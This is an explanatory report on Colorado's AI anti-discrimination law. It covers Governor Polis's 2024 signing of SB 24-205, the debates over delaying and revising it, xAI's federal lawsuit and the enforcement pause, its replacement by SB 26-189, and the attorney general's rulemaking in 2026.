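Polis had until 7 June to sign or veto the bill, which would otherwise have become law automatically. People at the Capitol speculated about a veto. But earlier in May he had told reporters that he was comfortable with the bill because its late start date would leave "ample time for any improvements", according to The Colorado Sun.

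Polis signed the bill on 17 May. Most of his signing statement, a letter to the legislature, was critical of the bill. But he wrote that the guardrails, long timeline and limitations in the final version were "adequate for me to sign this legislation today", Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* reported. He also supported the aim of preventing discrimination and hoped the law would further a national conversation about AI.

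Polis first objected to the burden on companies. He described a "complex compliance regime" for "all developers and deployers of AI" in Colorado, with "narrow exceptions for small deployers". The word "all" was misleading, because most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems. Scherer, by contrast, called the exemption for small deployers far too broad. Its breadth in practice would have depended on how many small firms lost it by training systems on their own data.

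Polis shared the U.S. Chamber's concern about a patchwork of state laws. According to Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*, he wrote that differing state rules could hold back innovation and deter competition, and that the federal government was better placed to protect consumers while giving companies "a level playing field across states". In May 2024 the patchwork was still mostly a prediction, since no other state had enacted a law this broad. But the prediction was reasonable given the bills on AI in employment that Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, counted in California, New York, Illinois, Rhode Island and Washington, as well as the failed Connecticut bill.

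Polis asked Congress to override the law he had just signed with a national one. Seyfarth thought this was unlikely to happen soon. Two days before the signing, a bipartisan Senate group had published a roadmap on AI that contained no specific legislative proposals on employment.

### Discrimination without intent

Polis also wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked legislators to re-examine that approach.

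This was an incomplete account of existing law. American courts have long recognised disparate impact, under which a rule that looks neutral can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended harm. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied this principle to a power company that required diplomas and general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. In 2015 the court held that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact. So employers and landlords could already be liable for some unintended discrimination, whether or not they used AI.

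Polis's point was stronger in other fields. In 2001, for example, the Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under the main federal law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, which include most schools. But SB 24-205 covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so a company could argue that the act did not prohibit an unintended difference that no other law prohibited.

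To hold a company liable, the attorney general would have had to show that it had not used reasonable care or had broken one of the act's specific requirements, and a bad result alone would not have been enough. The act was new mainly in requiring companies to take precautions and keep records before anyone was harmed, whatever their intentions.

Legislators had also narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination late in the process. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), which the Senate adopted on 2 May, still covered systems that increased the risk of discrimination, even if none occurred. The focus on results that troubled Polis was therefore partly a concession to companies.

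Polis made a better argument about consistency when he asked legislators to consider the effect of "a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI systems only". Under such a framework, a company that rejected applicants unfairly might face a different legal test if it used software than if it used a paper form. Chamber of Progress had raised a similar concern a week earlier, and so had the Center for Democracy & Technology in April, though the Center feared that the separate rules would be too lenient.

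### The request for changes

Polis encouraged the bill's sponsors to "significantly improve" their approach before the law took effect. He wanted industry leaders and other interested groups to "fine tune the provisions" so the law would not hamper new technology. If Congress did not act, he wanted the legislature to amend the law in line with evidence-based recommendations. He did not draft replacement wording or say which duties he would remove.

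Legislators already had a forum for this work, a task force on AI. In the same session they had passed House Bill 24-1468, which expanded the task force from 15 to 17 members and broadened its work on bias, The Colorado Sun reported. The bill reserved places for an expert in generative AI and an advocate for people who had experienced discrimination by AI. Rodriguez, too, called the law a "first step" and expected legislation to change as AI did. On 24 May, a week after the signing, Chamber of Progress and 15 other groups asked Polis to include them in the revision, in a letter published by AFSA (2024), a trade association for consumer lenders.

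## How was the law delayed and then replaced?

SB 24-205 was never enforced. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Promises of revision in 2024

The *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), sent on 24 May, had support from well beyond the technology industry. Chamber of Progress and TechNet signed it alongside the Colorado Hospital Association, the Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group, and associations of lenders, payment firms and advertisers. The signatories thanked Polis for the concerns he expressed in his signing statement and asked to discuss changes to the law in a task force like the one in HB 24-1468.

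The signers had one new complaint about the process. They said that because Rodriguez and Maroney wanted matching bills, Colorado groups had to watch the amendments in Connecticut to learn what would be added to their own bill a week or two later. The signers conceded that the two senators had been trying to avoid a patchwork, but argued that a late start date would not reduce the risks to business and that the attorney general's broad power to write rules added to the uncertainty. Chamber of Progress, which had asked Polis for a veto two weeks earlier, now wanted to help rewrite the law.

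In an open letter from the State of Colorado (2024) on 13 June, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to revise the law before it took effect. They named five areas:

- narrowing the definition of AI systems to those with the highest risk
- regulating the developers of those systems rather than smaller companies that use AI inside bought software
- replacing advance disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact
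- "making clear" that a consumer's right of appeal meant an appeal to the attorney general
- considering other ways to attract technology companies, especially young ones

The fourth promise would have changed the act rather than clarified it, because the signed version required the deployer itself to offer the appeal. In the car-loan example, the refused applicant would have lost the chance to have someone at the lender re-examine her file. She could have asked the attorney general to investigate, but without advance disclosure she might not have known that a model had scored her. The three officials also said they were open to delaying the law so it would match other states' rules.

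Chamber of Progress then wrote to the task force, which Rodriguez chaired. Its comments, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205*, are dated 17 December 2025, but they were online by January 2025, so the year should almost certainly be 2024. Marshall asked the task force to recommend a delay "at a minimum", which the veto letter had not requested. Marshall also wanted to replace the law's general approach with policies for particular sectors if existing civil rights law turned out to have "algorithmic loopholes", though the comments do not identify any.

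Marshall argued that the long list of exceptions to the definition of AI proved how hard it was to regulate AI without regulating all software. In the signed act, however, those exceptions applied to the definition of a high-risk system. Marshall also warned of "offline discriminatory arbitrage", in which a company escapes the law's extra scrutiny by discriminating without software. A company could do this, but existing law would still forbid the discrimination.

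In the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, consumer, labour and civil rights groups supported keeping the law and strengthening it. They valued its broad coverage, notices, impact assessments, and rights to an explanation and an appeal. They considered the argument over the definition of AI mostly irrelevant, because the law used the term on its own only in the duty to tell people they were dealing with AI. This was a little too dismissive, because a system also had to meet the definition to count as high-risk.

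The coalition warned that many provisions the industry disliked were already compromises, and that if legislators reopened them, it would push for changes in the other direction. It wanted consumers and district attorneys to be able to sue, and companies to have to test whether their systems measured what they were supposed to. It also wanted to limit the defence for cured violations to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 people. It objected that a deployer with fewer than 50 employees could use a system on a very large number of consumers and still qualify for the exemption.

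### The delay of 2025

The task force reported in February 2025 and sorted the proposed changes by how close the two sides were to agreement. The sides were furthest apart on some of the most important ones, including changes to the duty of reasonable care and the exemption for small deployers.

Rodriguez introduced an amending bill, SB 25-318, in late April, again near the end of the session. It would have reduced companies' duties and given them more time, but it did not win enough support from either side, and a Senate committee dropped it on 5 May at Rodriguez's request. The same day, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and several of Colorado's members of Congress asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027. Legislators ended the session two days later without delaying the law.

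The Consumer Technology Association took up the request on 19 May. Its chief executive, Gary Shapiro, thanked Polis for trying and asked him to have a special session consider delaying the law until 2027. Shapiro (2025) argued that companies would otherwise spend the rest of the year preparing for a law that might change before it took effect. The concern was reasonable, though the industry's own campaign for changes added to the uncertainty. Shapiro also said that Colorado's approach to AI would probably affect its rating in the association's scorecard of innovative states, and that Polis had expressed support for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

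Polis called a special session in August, mainly to deal with a budget shortfall, and put the AI law on the agenda. Rodriguez tried again to pass a substantive rewrite, but negotiations broke down over how developers and deployers should share liability. Legislators agreed only to delay the law's start date to 30 June 2026. A bill in the Colorado General Assembly had proposed 1 October 2026, and the business groups wanted 2027. The delay left one more regular session to rewrite the law.

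### xAI's lawsuit and the court's order

Polis convened a working group that autumn, and in March 2026 he released its framework. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the framework dropped bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk, and relied on notices instead. Developers would be liable for discrimination when a customer used their technology as designed, and deployers would be liable when they had modified it or used it differently. But by late April, with about two weeks of the session left, nobody had introduced a bill.

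Meanwhile xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April to block SB 24-205. It argued that the law's discrimination provisions would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred viewpoints. It also relied on due process, equal protection and the limits on states' power to burden interstate commerce, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) explained. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. This was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order.

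xAI and the Justice Department complained of "state-enforced orthodoxy" on diversity. They could point to a real asymmetry in the act, which exempted the use of a system to widen a pool of applicants for the sake of diversity. On the other hand, the act's duty of care covered only high-risk systems and unlawful discrimination. The court has not ruled on these arguments.

Weiser did not defend the law at this stage. In a joint motion, quoted in Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), he said he did not intend to enforce SB 24-205 or any replacement until after the rulemaking process. The order that followed on 27 April bound him and went further than his stated intention.

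Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, granted a revised motion from the parties. The order bars the attorney general from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's upcoming request for a preliminary injunction. It covers SB 24-205 and any law passed in the 2026 session to replace it, but it does not suspend either law or find anything unconstitutional. Because only the attorney general could enforce SB 24-205, companies would not face enforcement under it for violations during that period.

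The order requires xAI to file its request within 28 days after the "final adoption of rulemaking" under the old law or its replacement, so the period had not begun in June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), instead gave a deadline of 11 June 2026, 28 days after Polis signed the replacement.

### SB 26-189

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, the Senate accepted the House's changes on 12 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill passed in eleven days, much faster than the 2024 bill, which business groups had called rushed.

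This time most of the bargaining took place before the bill was signed. Technology companies, business associations, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition negotiated for six months, and representatives of all these interests stood beside Polis at the signing, according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026). Rodriguez called the result a bill "that nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with". He told CBS News, in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), that the first law had been "pretty aggressive". It is unclear whether Chamber of Progress took part in the talks or made any public statement on the law in 2025 or 2026.

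The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data and computes outputs, such as scores or rankings, used in decisions about people. It imposes duties when an output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under SB 24-205, an output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome.

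| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Developers and deployers | None |
| Impact assessments | At least yearly, and after substantial modifications | None |
| Public statements | By developers and deployers, on their systems and how they managed risks | None |
| Notice before a decision | To the consumer, with a description of the system | That ADMT is in use and how to learn more; a prominent public notice is enough |
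| Explanation after an adverse decision | The principal reasons, including the system's contribution | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the ADMT's role; details of the system and data on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can override the decision |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
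| Chance to cure | No set period; a defence for companies that found and cured violations | 60 days after notice if the attorney general thinks a cure possible, except for knowing or repeated violations; ends in 2030 |
| Small deployers | Partial exemption below 50 employees | No exemption |

The new law no longer exempts small deployers, but this has little effect on small companies because it also drops the duties the exemption covered. The signed text still requires notice before a decision, although the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) told clients that this requirement had been removed. The new law also drops the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but a separate 2026 act, HB 26-1263, puts a similar duty on chatbot operators.

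SB 26-189 removes most of the work the car-loan company had to do before anyone applied. The company needs no risk programme, assessment or yearly review, and it can give notice through a link beside its application form. When it refuses the applicant, it can use the notice that federal credit law already requires, as long as that notice also includes the information required by Colorado. She can have her record corrected if it includes someone else's missed payment, but she cannot demand a correction of the score itself. If the company discovers that the model has been unlawfully rejecting one ethnic group, SB 26-189 does not require it to tell the attorney general.

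The new law does more than its predecessor on liability. If the applicant sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between the lender and the software firm according to each one's share. The software firm is liable only if the lender used the model in a way the firm intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. But the new law gives the applicant less help than the old one in finding out that she has a case, because it requires a description of the model's role rather than the principal reasons for the refusal.

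Michelle Daily, a lawyer and veterinarian who testified for the bill, told senators that she had applied for scientific writing jobs at 60 without getting an interview. A career coach told her that AI programs were rejecting her for having too much experience and an unusual range of degrees. Daily called the bill "not ideal" but said it would have made a difference in her case, because she could have asked for human review.

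A violation can cost up to $20,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026), but enforcement may be limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

### Whether the 2024 law ever took effect

After Polis signed the replacement law, some reports still said the old law would start on 30 June. On 8 June, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) called that date the country's first real deadline for AI enforcement. The article was wrong about enforcement, which the court had ruled out in April.

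SB 26-189 delays almost all of its provisions, including the repeal of SB 24-205, until 1 January 2027. Only a few parts, mainly on rulemaking and funding, took effect when Polis signed it. The old law's duties therefore appear to have formally taken effect on 30 June 2026, for six months, although ArentFox Schiff wrote that Colorado had scrapped the law before it could take effect.

The attorney general's documents fit this reading. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law (2026) still cited the rulemaking section of SB 24-205 as part of its authority for new rules, so at least that section was in force. Whether the law was in force made little practical difference to companies, because the court's order protected them from action by the attorney general over anything they did in those months. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the old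 law most accurately, as "never implemented" (*A view from DC*, 2026).

### The attorney general's rules

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what companies tell people after an adverse decision and on the rights to correction and human review. He may also clarify the phrase "materially influence", which most of the argument in 2026 was about.

In July the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had signed the joint letter of May 2024, asked for a stricter test like California's, where the rules apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making (CCIA, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had joined the coalition for a stronger law, and two other groups instead asked the attorney general to use the rules to close loopholes in the statute (EPIC, 2026).

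Colorado Attorney General Weiser's office published a first draft on 11 August and planned a revised one by 23 September, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The interim draft came out on 6 October, less than three months before the law takes effect.

Under the interim draft, the attorney general would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A loan officer who studies a file and independently reaches the same conclusion as the model would trigger it, so a more accurate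 model would trigger it more often (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

Crenshaw is right that agreement alone does not prove influence. But the company knows how its loan officer worked and the applicant does not, which is a good reason to make the company produce the evidence. Without some presumption, an employer or lender could avoid the law by saying that its staff always make up their own minds.

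Crenshaw also opposed a rule that would make deployers name their sources of personal data, including data brokers, schools and employers. The statute requires the "types, categories, and sources" of the data, and Crenshaw argued that listing categories would be pointless if companies had to name every source. The wording can also support the opposite reading, since "sources" would add little if categories were enough. Crenshaw's practical objection is stronger. The draft would presume that a deployer knows where its vendor's data broker got its information, but the deployer may not know.

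Business groups also wanted more time. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw pointed out that this statement does not bind the office, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other groups made similar complaints about the schedule at the public hearing on 26 October.

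EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed comments the same day. They called the draft a positive step but thought it still left deployers ways to evade their duties. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

No final rules had been reported by early December 2026. The law's duties are due to begin on 1 January, whether or not companies have had time to study the rules, but the court's order already gives companies part of the grace period they want. If Weiser adopts the rules on the last permitted day, xAI will have until late January to ask for an injunction, and the court will need time to rule. Unless the court changes its order, the attorney general cannot act on any violation that occurs before the ruling or in the 14 days after it.
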